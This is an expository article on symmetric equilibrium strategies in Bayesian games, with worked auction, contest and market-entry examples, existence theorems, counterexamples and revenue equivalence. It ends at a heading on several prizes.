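# Symmetric equilibrium strategies among identical agents in Bayesian games, and how differences between groups break them

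## Bayesian games, identical agents and what a symmetric equilibrium is

A Bayesian game models a strategic situation in which each participant knows something about itself that the others do not. In an auction, the standard example, a bidder knows what the item is worth to it but can only estimate what it is worth to its rivals. In a contest for prizes, a contestant usually knows its own ability better than its competitors do. Economists and computer scientists who study these games very often assume that participants who look the same beforehand will follow the same rule of behaviour. This assumption is convenient because it replaces many unknown strategies with one. Depending on the game, it is either a theorem or a modelling choice, and authors do not always make clear which.

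The economist John Harsanyi introduced the framework in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) to deal with an infinite regress. If I do not know your payoffs, my choice depends on my beliefs about them, on my beliefs about your beliefs about mine, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this regress by starting the game with a lottery, in which chance draws a "type" for every player that sums up that player's private information. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the lottery's probabilities. Harsanyi also described an equivalent version in which chance draws each player from a population containing individuals of different types. Two agents are identical in this version when chance draws them from the same population and the rules treat them alike, even though the individuals drawn may be quite different.

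### One auction with two bidders

Suppose a seller offers one item to two bidders. Each submits a sealed bid, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays its bid. Each bidder's value for the item is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on [0,1]. The value is the bidder's type, and the uniform distribution, which both bidders know, is the prior.

A strategy in this game is a rule that gives a bid for every value the bidder might have. For example, the strategy "bid half my value" prescribes a bid of 0.40 at a value of 0.80. A mixed strategy instead gives a probability distribution over bids for each value. A pair of strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, at every possible value, each bidder's prescribed bid maximises their expected payoff, given the other bidder's strategy and the distribution of the other bidder's value.

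Hartline (2013), in *Equilibrium*, finds an equilibrium of this auction by guessing it and then checking the guess. The guess is that both bidders bid half their value. To check it, fix bidder 1's value at v and let bidder 2 follow the rule. A bid of b, for b up to 1/2, wins whenever bidder 2's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. Bidder 1's expected payoff is therefore

(v − b) × 2b = 2vb − 2b².

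The derivative with respect to b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2, and the payoff falls on either side. Bidding above 1/2 gains nothing, since 1/2 beats every bid that bidder 2 makes. So bidding half one's value is the best reply to an opponent who does the same, and the same calculation holds with the bidders exchanged. For example, at a value of 0.80, a bid of 0.40 wins with probability 0.80 and earns 0.32 on average, while bids of 0.30 and 0.50 both earn 0.30.

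One need not pull the number one half out of the air. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, guess only that the two bidders share some smooth, increasing strategy s. A bidder with value v who bids as if its value were z then wins with probability z and earns (v − s(z)) × z on average. In equilibrium the best pretence must be no pretence, z = v, and this condition, together with s(0) = 0, forces s(v) = v/2. (With n bidders the same method gives the fraction (n − 1)/n.)

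Bidders who share a strategy can still bid differently. If their values turn out to be 0.80 and 0.30, they bid 0.40 and 0.15, and the difference comes entirely from their types. Hartline distinguishes three stages of a Bayesian game. The two bidders are identical only at the ex ante stage, before their values are drawn. At the interim stage each has learned its own value, and the equilibrium condition applies. At the ex post stage all the actions are known. Seeing two different bids in a single auction therefore doesn't show whether the strategies differ.

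### Four formats

The example is a first-price auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 0.40 and 0.15, the winner pays 0.40 in a first-price auction and 0.15 in a second-price auction. In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins, not what it pays, so bidding its full value is optimal for a bidder who knows that value, whatever the others do.

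In an all-pay contest, the highest bidder wins the prize, but every bidder pays its own bid. With the two bids above, one bidder would pay 0.40 and win the prize, while the other would pay 0.15 and get nothing. A patent race has this structure because the losers do not get their research budgets back.

A rank-order contest extends the all-pay contest to several prizes, which go to participants in order of output. *Contests to Incentivize a Target Group* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2022) uses a typical version, in which an agent of ability v who produces output b has a payoff of its prize minus b/v. The same output therefore reduces an abler agent's payoff by less. Multiplying the payoff by v, which is constant for each agent, gives v times the prize, minus b, and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Ability then enters exactly as a bidder's value does in an all-pay auction, which is why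 results carry over so easily between the auction and contest literatures.

### When a game is symmetric

Informally, a game is symmetric if nothing in it changes when the agents swap names. For a Bayesian game this comes to four requirements.

All agents must have the same possible actions and the same possible types. This condition usually holds, but a rule that lets only some bidders bid above a cap would violate it.

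When agents are renamed, their payoffs must move with them. Let π be a reassignment of names that gives each agent i's action and type to agent π(i). Agent π(i)'s payoff after the reassignment must equal agent i's payoff before it, for every i and every π. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, shows that a well-known definition from a 1986 paper by Dasgupta and Maskin moves the actions in the opposite direction to the players. This is harmless with two players, but with three or more, the condition holds only in games where all players always receive the same payoff. It would exclude every ordinary auction, because the winner gets the item and the losers do not. Ham also describes weaker kinds of symmetry. For example, three players around a table may be indifferent to everyone moving one seat to the left and yet care if two neighbours change places. Analysts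 of auctions normally want symmetry under every permutation.

The joint distribution of types must be exchangeable, which means that every permutation of a list of types is as likely as the list itself. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but so do some correlated types. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, built their general symmetric model on exchangeability rather than independence to cover cases like the sale of a painting, where a bidder who finds the work very beautiful expects others to admire it too. Exchangeable types can also be negatively correlated, as in an example from *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025), where the two bidders' values are (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) or (1, 0) with equal probability. A bidder with value 1 knows that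 its rival has value 0, but swapping the bidders leaves the distribution unchanged.

Agents may not be identical even if each agent's type, taken alone, has the same distribution. Suppose that two bidders' values are (low, middle), (middle, high) or (high, low), each with probability one third. Each bidder is equally likely to have each value. But bidder 1 can infer from a low value that its rival's value is middle, while bidder 2 can infer from a low value that its rival's is high. The bidders therefore face different problems at the same type and have no reason to bid alike.

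Finally, the rule for breaking ties must not depend on who the bidders are. The usual choice is a fair lottery among the highest bidders. If ties always went to bidder 1, bidder 2 would have to bid one step above bidder 1 to win, and the game would no longer be symmetric. The tie-breaking rule matters when bids come from a grid, such as whole cents. When types have no atoms (single values with positive probability) and bids vary continuously with type, ties have probability zero, so the rule makes no difference, as Elkind and colleagues note of their contest.

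A symmetric equilibrium is an equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy. That strategy may have to be mixed. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues recall that a first-price auction with finitely many values and bids can lack a pure-strategy equilibrium, even with two bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. When the shared strategy requires agents to randomise, two agents of the same type can submit different bids.

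### Three claims in one assumption

The phrase "we may assume symmetric strategies" can mean three different things: that the game has at least one symmetric equilibrium, that every equilibrium is symmetric, or that the symmetric equilibrium is the reasonable prediction when asymmetric ones also exist.

Some uses of symmetric equilibrium require only that one exists, while others also require a reason to expect agents to play it. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (2026) needs only existence. It considers only symmetric equilibria because this restriction does not weaken a positive result, since an algorithm that finds a symmetric equilibrium has still found an equilibrium. *Optimal grading contests* (2022) ranks prize schemes by the average effort that agents exert in the symmetric equilibrium. Using that ranking to advise someone running a contest also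 requires believing that the contestants will play that equilibrium, either because it is unique or because there is a reason they would select it over others.

A symmetric game does not automatically have a symmetric equilibrium. Swapping the players' names in any equilibrium gives another equilibrium, but the two may differ. General existence theorems for Bayesian games do not by themselves guarantee a symmetric equilibrium either. An appendix to *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) notes this for its own rank-order contests, where the standard theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium but not a symmetric one, so symmetry needs an additional argument.

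The guess-and-check calculation showed that bidding half one's value is an equilibrium, but it left open whether there are others. A proof of uniqueness must also rule out all the asymmetric candidates. Roughgarden and colleagues report that the two-bidder auction has no other equilibria, and they credit the general result for first-price auctions with independent, identically distributed values to a 2013 paper by Chawla and Hartline. The result does not extend to every auction with identical bidders. *Auctions with Contract Design* (2026) gives a second-price example in which two bidders, with types uniform on [0,1], each choose between two actions according to whether their type exceeds a threshold. The example has a symmetric equilibrium and another with thresholds of 3/5 and 2/5. Each threshold is the type at which a bidder is indifferent between the actions, given the other's threshold.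 These indifference conditions are quadratic, so they can have more than one solution.

A game with "a unique symmetric equilibrium" has only one symmetric equilibrium, but it may also have asymmetric ones. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses an example. Each of N players draws values at random, at a cost c per draw, and chooses when to stop; the highest accepted value wins a prize W. In the only symmetric equilibrium, every player accepts a given draw with probability Nc/W. With two players, there is no other equilibrium. With three or more, there are also asymmetric equilibria, in which some players are choosier than the rest and earn a profit, while the others break even.

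With three players, a cost of 1 and a prize of 96, the conditions can be solved by hand. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player accepts one draw in 32 on average and has an expected net payoff of zero. In another equilibrium, one player accepts one draw in 36 and the other two accept one in 27. The choosier player nets 6 on average and the others net nothing. All three have the same costs, prize and distribution of draws, so nothing in the game determines which of them is the choosier one.

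Ozdenoren and Erkurt concentrate on the symmetric equilibrium because the players are identical ex ante. They add that the asymmetric equilibria are fragile, because if the players with high thresholds occasionally submitted a low value by mistake, the others would want to raise their own thresholds and the equilibrium would break down. Milgrom and Weber assume that competitive behaviour is symmetric equilibrium behaviour.

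How good this premise is depends on the game. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other. In Hartline's version, both lose 10 if neither swerves and both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 1. There are two asymmetric equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other stays on course. In the symmetric equilibrium, each swerves with probability 0.9 and expects −0.1. If they could toss a coin to assign the roles, each would expect 0. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, observe that if each player instead looks for an asymmetric equilibrium independently and settles on the one it likes best, both stay on course and get the worst outcome. The case for the symmetric equilibrium is strongest among strangers who have no way to assign roles, and it weakens if they can talk or have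 a history.

### Agents that come in groups

Agents often differ. If one bidder's values are uniform on [0,1] and the other's on [0,2], the rule "bid half your value" is not an equilibrium, because a bidder with value 2 would bid 1 against a rival who never bids more than 1/2. Symmetry may still hold within groups. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues define a group-symmetric prior by dividing the bidders into k groups and requiring that the joint distribution stay the same when two members of the same group swap values. With k = 1 this is full symmetry, and when every bidder is in a separate group the condition imposes no restriction.

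The corresponding solution is a group-symmetric equilibrium, in which agents in the same group share a strategy and different groups may use different ones. An auction with ten large firms and forty small ones then has two unknown strategies instead of fifty. The questions of existence, uniqueness and selection arise again within each group. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues answer at least the existence question for a broad class of first-price auctions, where bids lie on a finite grid and values are independent or positively related in Milgrom and Weber's sense.

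What counts as a group depends partly on what the type includes. Elkind and colleagues study contests in which each agent belongs to a target group with the same probability μ, independently of the others. Abilities follow a distribution F in the target group and G in the remaining group, and each group uses its own strategy. If the group label is treated as part of the type, the agents are identical before the labels are drawn, and the two strategies form a single shared strategy that depends on both label and ability. This doesn't work when everybody knows beforehand that bidder 1 is the large firm.

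## Why an equilibrium with a shared strategy exists

Suppose two identical firms each decide whether to enter a new market. Entry costs 0.4. A firm that enters alone earns 1 before that cost, but if both enter, competition drives their earnings to zero. Each would then lose 0.4 and do better by staying out. If neither enters, either firm could make a profit of 0.6 by entering alone. As in the game of chicken, the only pure-strategy equilibria are therefore asymmetric, with one firm entering and the other staying out.

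The firms can share an equilibrium strategy only if they randomise. If each enters with probability 0.6, an entrant has the market to itself with probability 0.4, so its expected revenue equals its cost. Entering and staying out then both earn zero on average, so neither firm can gain by changing its probabilities. Every finite game with identical players has an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy, provided they can randomise.

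### Nash's theorem

Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has an equilibrium that is unchanged by every symmetry of the game. A symmetry is a relabelling of players and strategies that leaves the payoff functions the same. If swapping any two players is a symmetry, all players use the same strategy in this equilibrium.

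Nash's proof is based on a rule for adjusting mixed strategies. Each pure strategy has a gain, which is how much more it would earn than the player's current mixture, or zero if it would earn less. The rule adds each gain to that strategy's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In the entry game, if both firms enter with probability 0.5, entering earns 0.1 and the mixture earns 0.05. Entering therefore has a gain of 0.05, and the probability of entry rises to 0.55/1.05, or about 0.52. If both enter with probability 0.9, staying out has a gain of 0.27, and the probability of entry falls to 0.9/1.27, or about 0.71. If both enter with probability 0.6, neither strategy has a positive gain, so the probability stays at 0.6.

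The profiles that this rule leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria. In an equilibrium no pure strategy has a gain, so the rule changes nothing. Conversely, every mixture includes at least one pure strategy that earns no more than the mixture's average and so has no gain. If any other strategy had a gain, rescaling would shrink this strategy's probability. So if the rule changes nothing, all the gains are zero and the profile is an equilibrium.

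Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that the rule leaves some symmetric profile unchanged. The theorem states that a continuous map from a nonempty, closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. Nash applied it to the set of symmetric profiles. This set is nonempty because all players can choose uniformly among their strategies, and it is convex because averaging two symmetric profiles gives another. The rule maps the set into itself because identical players who face identical opponents have the same gains and adjust in the same way. The fixed point is therefore a symmetric equilibrium.

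An equivalent argument uses the set of best replies to opponents who all use a mixture σ. This set is the same for every player, and it is convex because any mixture of best replies is also a best reply. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps whose values are convex sets, then yields a σ that is a best reply to itself. The argument fails if players cannot mix. In the entry game, the best reply switches from entering to staying out as the rival's probability of entry passes 0.6, so only a mixture can be a best reply to itself.

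Nash's definition also covers symmetries that relabel actions. Suppose two drivers need only choose the same side of the road. Exchanging left and right for both drivers is a symmetry, so in the equilibrium that respects every symmetry, each driver picks a side at random. Both drivers keeping left is also an equilibrium with a shared strategy, and it is much better for them. The proof works for any collection of symmetries, so an analyst who cares only about treating players alike can require symmetry only under swaps of players.

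### Types and groups

Nash's theorem applies to a Bayesian game with finitely many types and actions if each complete plan, with one action for each type, is treated as a single pure strategy. A plan's payoff is the average over the draw of types. In an auction with three possible values and four permitted bids, for example, each bidder has 4³ = 64 plans. If the actions, payoffs, prior and tie-breaking rule are all symmetric, swapping two bidders' plans swaps their average payoffs. The theorem then gives an equilibrium in which every bidder uses the same probabilities to choose among the 64 plans.

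This is an equilibrium for each type as well as on average. If a type that occurs with positive probability had a better action, assigning it that action in every plan would raise the average payoff. The lottery over plans implies a lottery over bids at each value, which is the shared mixed strategy.

Players may need to randomise even when they have private information. Kaplan and Zamir (2014), in *Advances in Auctions*, give the example of a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A bidder with value 1 cannot settle on a fixed bid, because a rival with the same value would bid just above it. In the only equilibrium, a bidder with value 0 bids 0, and a bidder with value 1 randomises, bidding at most b with probability b/(1 − b), for b between 0 and 1/2. A bid of 0.25, for example, wins with probability 2/3 and earns 0.50 on average,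 as does every other positive bid up to 1/2.

The same argument works when agents are divided into groups and the game is unchanged by swapping agents within a group. The strategy profiles in which members of each group use the same mixed strategy again form a non-empty convex set, and the adjustment rule maps this set into itself. So every such finite game has a group-symmetric equilibrium, however many groups there are.

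A third firm, with a cost of 0.25, now joins the entry game, and a firm again earns 1 only if it enters alone. In one group-symmetric equilibrium, the two firms with cost 0.4 each enter with probability 0.5 and the third enters with probability 0.2. Each high-cost firm then has the market to itself with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the low-cost firm with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so all three break even on average. The low-cost firm enters less often than the others even though its cost is lower. In the other two group-symmetric equilibria, either the low-cost firm enters for certain and the others stay out, or it stays out and the others each enter with probability 0.6.

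### Private costs in place of coin tosses

Few managers would describe their entry decisions as coin tosses. A small amount of private information makes the tosses unnecessary. Return to the two identical firms, and suppose that each firm's cost is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on [0.3, 0.5], which only the firm itself observes. Let both follow the rule "enter if my cost is below k". A firm's rival then enters with probability (k − 0.3)/0.2. At a cost of exactly k, the firm must be indifferent, so the probability that its rival stays out must equal k:

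1 − (k − 0.3)/0.2 = k.

The solution is k = 5/12, or about 0.417. Firms with lower costs strictly prefer to enter and those with higher costs strictly prefer to stay out, so nobody randomises, yet each firm enters with probability 0.583 from its rival's point of view. If the costs vary only between 0.39 and 0.41, the cutoff falls to about 0.402 and the probability of entry rises to 0.598. As the uncertainty vanishes, the probability approaches the 0.6 of the mixed equilibrium. (The equilibria with one firm in and one out survive as well.)

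The same exchange works in auctions. Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions*, show how to translate approximate mixed equilibria of auctions with discrete values into approximate pure equilibria of auctions with continuous values, and back. In the continuous auction, a bidder switches bids at a cutoff value instead of randomising between them.

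### Continuous types and payoffs that jump

Auction models usually allow a continuum of values and bids, which puts them outside Nash's theorem. With infinitely many types, the set of strategies has infinitely many dimensions, and a fixed-point theorem needs a notion of closeness under which that set is compact and payoffs are continuous. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, provided one by describing a strategy as a joint probability distribution over types and actions, in which the types follow the prior. The strategy "bid half my value", for instance, puts all the probability on the line where the bid is half the value. Strategies in this form can be averaged, and small changes in them change expected payoffs only slightly if the payoffs are continuous in the actions.

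Milgrom and Weber also needed to restrict the correlation between types. Any set of type combinations that would have probability zero under independent draws must also have probability zero under the actual prior. Two bidders who always have the same continuously distributed value violate this condition, because independent draws would match with probability zero. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, notes a 2003 result by Simon that a game without this restriction may have no equilibrium, even with finitely many actions. When the conditions hold and the game is symmetric, the earlier argument still works, and the goal is to find a single joint distribution that is a best reply to itself.

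Auction payoffs, however, are not continuous. A bidder who raises a tied bid by a cent goes from winning half the time to winning every time. Reny gives an example with a first-price auction between two bidders whose values are uniform on [1,3]. Suppose both bid slightly less than 1 when their value is at most 2, and exactly 1 when it is higher. As the lower bid approaches 1, each bidder's expected payoff approaches 5/8. In the limit both always bid 1, and the payoff is only 1/2, because high-value bidders now tie with the low-value bidders they used to outbid. An argument that approximates an equilibrium by a sequence of strategies can therefore end at a profile whose payoffs are quite different from those along the sequence.

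*On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny, 1999) handles such jumps with a condition called better-reply security. Whenever strategies approach a profile that is not an equilibrium and payoffs approach some limit, some player must have a strategy that earns strictly more than its limit payoff, even if the others deviate slightly from that profile. In the example, a bidder could always bid 9/8. The average value is 2, so this earns at least 3/4 as long as the rival bids below 9/8 with probability at least 6/7. Since 3/4 exceeds 5/8, the jump does not violate the condition here. An equilibrium exists if better-reply security holds, the strategy sets are compact and convex, and each payoff is quasiconcave in the player's own strategy. Mixing satisfies this last requirement automatically.

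For identical players, it is enough to check a "diagonal" version of the condition, which considers only profiles in which everyone uses the same strategy. Whenever a shared strategy is not an equilibrium, a player must be able to secure more than the limit of the payoffs as shared strategies converge to it, even if the opponents all make the same small deviation. The conclusion is also stronger, because the equilibrium is symmetric.

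Checking the diagonal condition directly can be difficult, and the 1999 paper offered a simpler test that contained an error. *Diagonal payoff security and equilibrium existence in quasi-symmetric discontinuous games* (Ewerhart, 2022) gives a counterexample. Two players choose numbers in [0,1]. A player who chooses x gets x if the other's number is below 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. If both choose the same number below 1/2, either would gain by switching to 1. If both choose the same number from 1/2 upwards, either would gain by switching to 0. The game therefore has no symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies, even though it passes the published test. It does have a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. *Corrigendum to “On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium”* (Ewerhart and Reny) traces the error to two missing symbols.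 The test required players to be able to secure the payoff from the shared strategy, but it should have required them to be able to secure the payoff from any deviation. The main theorem on symmetric equilibrium was unaffected.

In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026) apply Reny's theorem to rank-order contests between identical contestants who have no private information. Each contestant chooses a quality q at a cost of q raised to a fixed power, and the prizes depend on rank. Unless all prizes are equal, no pure equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem does not apply because payoffs jump wherever two contestants tie, but they verify Reny's conditions and obtain a symmetric mixed equilibrium. They then show that it is the only symmetric one. Barut and Kovenock had earlier proved existence for linear costs by solving the equilibrium conditions and checking the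 answer, a method that depends much more on the details of the model.

### Shared strategies that rise with value

These results may give a mixed strategy, but auction theorists usually want a bid function that rises with value. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, found a way to get one directly. Her single crossing condition applies when a player's opponents all use nondecreasing strategies. If a higher action is then at least as good as a lower one for some type of that player, it must also be at least as good for every higher type. A first-price auction with independent private values satisfies this condition because a higher bid wins more often and a bidder with a higher value gains more from each extra chance of winning.

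With finitely many bids, a nondecreasing strategy is a step function, so a list of the values at which the bid rises describes it completely. In the entry game, this list contains only the cutoff. Athey showed that, under single crossing and when types have no atoms, the lists that describe best replies form a convex set. Kakutani's theorem then applies to lists of a few numbers instead of to probability distributions over bids. If identical bidders must use the same list, the same argument gives a symmetric equilibrium.

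In the two-bidder auction with values uniform on [0,1] and bids restricted to multiples of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which both bidders bid 0 at low values, 0.1 from a value of about 0.15, 0.2 from 0.32, 0.3 from 0.55 and 0.4 from 0.67. These thresholds are the values at which a bidder is indifferent between adjacent bids. The resulting steps lie on both sides of the line "bid half my value", which is the equilibrium when all bids are allowed. Athey's existence proof for continuous bids works through such approximations. Bounded nondecreasing functions always have a convergent subsequence, and if the bidders share a strategy in each approximation, they also share the limit. For auctions, she uses the structure of the game to rule out troublesome ties in the limit.

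Her result also covers bidders who differ from one another, but single crossing can fail when three or more such bidders have correlated information about each other's values. In an example from Reny and Zamir's *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* (2004), a bidder's best bid among 0, 120 and 167 falls from 167 to 120 when its signal improves. This happens because both rivals sometimes bid 120, and with a better signal the bidder expects to share more of the ties in which the item is worthless to it. Reny and Zamir proved that an equilibrium still exists by giving each bidder its own grid of bids, so that serious bids never tie, and then refining the grids. Separate grids make the approximating games asymmetric even when the bidders are identical, so this proof yields an equilibrium in nondecreasing strategies but doesn't show that identical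 bidders use the same strategy. The symmetric case doesn't require separate grids, because single crossing holds when bidders with symmetric, positively related signals use the same bid function.

Kaplan and Zamir describe how Reny further extended the result in 2011, to types and actions with several dimensions. Reny replaced Kakutani's theorem with one by Eilenberg and Montgomery, which requires only that the set of best replies be contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving it. Contractibility is often much easier to establish than convexity.

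A symmetric auction may still have no equilibrium in which bids rise with values. Kaplan and Zamir describe an example from Jackson and Swinkels in which two bidders' values are uniformly distributed on the triangle where they sum to at most 1. The bidders are identical, but their values are negatively related. A bidder with a value of 1 knows that its rival's value is 0 and has no reason to bid above 0. If bids never fall as values rise, everyone must then bid 0, but almost any bidder could gain by bidding slightly more. Jackson and Swinkels proved that a wide class of auctions, including this one, has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

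Bidders must also randomise when values are discrete, but their bids can still be ordered by value. For independent, identically distributed values and a finite set of bids, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that a symmetric equilibrium exists in monotone mixed strategies, where a bidder may randomise but never bids less than someone with a lower value might. They also give an algorithm that efficiently approximates such an equilibrium to any fixed accuracy, although finding equilibria is computationally hard when bidders have different beliefs.

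### Symmetric games with no symmetric equilibrium

*Symmetric Games With Only Asymmetric Equilibria* (Fey, 2011) showed that the technical conditions in these theorems matter even when equilibria exist. In one of its games, two players each choose a number in [0,1], and both receive the larger number, except that both receive 0 if both choose 1. Any profile in which exactly one player chooses 1 is an equilibrium, since both then receive the highest possible payoff.

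No shared strategy, pure or mixed, is an equilibrium. If the strategy puts positive probability on 1, choosing 1 risks a collision and earns less than 1 on average, while choosing a number close enough to 1 earns more. If it puts no probability on 1, choosing 1 earns exactly 1, which is more than any choice the strategy prescribes would earn. The players' interests coincide completely, and the payoff is discontinuous only at (1,1).

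Payoffs in this game are not continuous. When both players choose the same number just below 1, their payoffs approach 1, but at (1,1) they drop to 0. Reny's weaker condition also fails, because it would require some player to be able to secure more than 1 and no outcome pays that much. Restricting the choices to multiples of 0.01 makes Nash's theorem apply again. In equilibrium, each player can then choose 1 with probability 1/101 and 0.99 otherwise, for an average payoff of about 0.99. As the grid becomes finer, the probability of choosing 1 shrinks to zero, but the other choice approaches 1, so the strategies converge on both players choosing 1 and receiving 0.

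In this game, a shared strategy can come arbitrarily close to equilibrium. For example, if both players choose 0.99, neither can gain more than 0.01 by deviating.

Fey's other example is almost zero-sum. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 1, and the player with the higher number wins a payoff of 1 from the other, except that a player who chooses 1 loses to any number strictly between 0 and 1. If one player chooses 1 and the other chooses 0, both receive a payoff of 1, and this is an equilibrium whichever player chooses 1. No shared strategy is an equilibrium. If the players share a strategy that never chooses 1, each earns zero on average, but either could gain by switching to a number close enough to 1 to win more often than they lose. If the shared strategy sometimes chooses 1, a player would do better by replacing 1 with a number just below it.

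If the game were exactly zero-sum, its asymmetric equilibria would imply a symmetric one. Equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so if (a, b) and (b, a) are equilibria, (a, a) is too. This argument doesn't require continuity or compactness, but it works only for two players. *Symmetric zero-sum games with only asymmetric equilibria* (Xefteris, 2015) gives counterexamples with more players, including a standard model of electoral competition with three candidates.

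Continuous payoffs alone do not guarantee a symmetric equilibrium either. A later paper with the same main title as Fey's, *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria* (2023), constructs two-player counterexamples with continuous payoffs but non-compact action sets.

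## Solving for the shared strategy in auctions and contests

An existence theorem guarantees that a shared strategy exists but doesn't identify it. For the standard auctions and contests, we can also calculate the strategy, and the calculation is short because there is only one function to solve for.

Suppose n bidders draw their values independently from a distribution F, so that F(v) is the probability that a given rival's value is below v. If all bidders use the same strategy and it rises with value, the bidder with the highest value always bids the most. A bidder with value v then wins exactly when all n − 1 rivals have lower values, which happens with probability F(v)^(n−1). With three bidders and values uniform on [0,1], for example, a bidder with value 0.80 wins with probability 0.64. This probability is the same in first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, although the bids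 differ. If every bidder followed a different strategy, bidder 1's chance of winning with a given bid would depend on n − 1 unknown functions, each of which would depend on the others.

### From expected payments to bids

Write G(v) for F(v)^(n−1), and let P(v) be the average payment of a bidder with value v, counting both wins and losses. A bidder with value v who bids as if its value were z wins with probability G(z) and pays P(z) on average, so it earns

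vG(z) − P(z).

As in the earlier example with uniform values, the best choice of z in equilibrium is v itself, so the derivative with respect to z must be zero there. This gives P′(v) = vG′(v): the cost of bidding slightly higher exactly offsets the value of the extra chance of winning. A bidder with the lowest possible value, a, never wins and pays nothing. Integrating from a to v gives

P(v) = ∫ₐᵛ t G′(t) dt = vG(v) − ∫ₐᵛ G(t) dt.

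*Optimal Auctions* (Riley and Samuelson, 1981) derives the expected payment this way for a family of auctions, without first solving for the bids. The bids then follow from each auction's payment rule.

In a first-price auction, a bidder pays its bid b(v) only when it wins, so P(v) = b(v)G(v). Dividing by G(v) gives

b(v) = v − [∫ₐᵛ F(t)^(n−1) dt] / F(v)^(n−1).

The second term is the amount by which the bidder shades its bid below its value. As Kaplan and Zamir put it, each bidder bids the highest value it expects among its rivals, given that it wins. In an all-pay auction, a bidder pays its bid whether it wins or loses, so the bid is P(v) itself:

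b(v) = vF(v)^(n−1) − ∫ₐᵛ F(t)^(n−1) dt.

With two bidders and values uniform on [0,1], G(v) = v and P(v) = v²/2, so the first-price bid is v/2 and the all-pay bid is v²/2. A bidder with a value of 0.80 bids 0.40 in the first-price auction but 0.32 in the all-pay auction, because there it also pays when it loses, which happens 20% of the time.

With three bidders, G(v) = v² and P(v) = 2v³/3, so the first-price bid is 2v/3 and the all-pay bid is 2v³/3. Adding the third bidder raises every first-price bid by a third, but raises all-pay bids only at values above 3/4. At a value of 0.80, the all-pay bid rises from 0.320 to 0.341. At 0.30, it falls from 0.045 to 0.018 because the chance of winning falls from 0.30 to 0.09.

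### Revenue equivalence

The derivation of P(v) did not use the payment rule, so any two auctions raise the same expected revenue if the bidder with the highest value always wins and a bidder with the lowest value pays nothing on average. Economists call this revenue equivalence. Milgrom and Weber add that the common revenue equals the expected second-highest value, because a second-price auction collects that amount when everyone bids their value.

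With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], a bidder with value v pays v²/2 on average. Averaged over all values, this is 1/6 per bidder, so expected revenue is 1/3. Direct calculation gives the same result for both the second-price auction, where revenue is the lower value, which averages 1/3, and the first-price auction, where revenue is half the higher value, which averages 2/3. With three bidders, expected revenue is 1/2 in all three formats.

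The three auctions raise equal revenue only on average. If the two bidders' values are 0.80 and 0.30, the seller receives 0.40 in the first-price auction, 0.30 in the second-price auction and 0.365 in the all-pay auction.

Revenue equivalence also makes it easier to find bids. Hartline recommends calculating the expected payment in an auction where the strategy is obvious, then finding the bids that produce the same payment under other rules. In a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], a bidder with value v wins with probability v and then pays v/2 on average, so its expected payment is v²/2. Matching this payment gives a bid of v/2 in the first-price auction and v²/2 in the all-pay auction.

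Riley and Samuelson extend the result to auctions that discourage low-value bidders from taking part. Expected revenue then depends only on the lowest value at which bidding is worthwhile. If the seller in the two-bidder example sets a minimum bid of 1/2, bidders with higher values bid v/2 + 1/(8v) in the first-price auction, and revenue rises from 1/3 to 5/12. The "sad loser" auction also raises 5/12. Each bidder who enters pays a fee of 1/4, the winner gets its bid back, and the loser forfeits its bid. Only bidders with values above 1/2 enter this auction too. A bidder with value 0.90 bids 2.80, more than three times its value, because it has only a 10% chance of losing the money.

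Revenue equivalence depends on the bidder with the highest value winning. In another of Riley and Samuelson's examples, one buyer makes an offer of at least 1/2 and the other may match it, as a tenant sometimes can when a house is for sale. The first buyer never offers more than 1/2, and the second buys at that price whenever it values the item at 1/2 or more, even if the first values it more. Expected revenue is 3/8 instead of 5/12. Equivalence can also fail when bidders come from groups with different value distributions, because the bidder with the highest value may lose.

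### Several prizes

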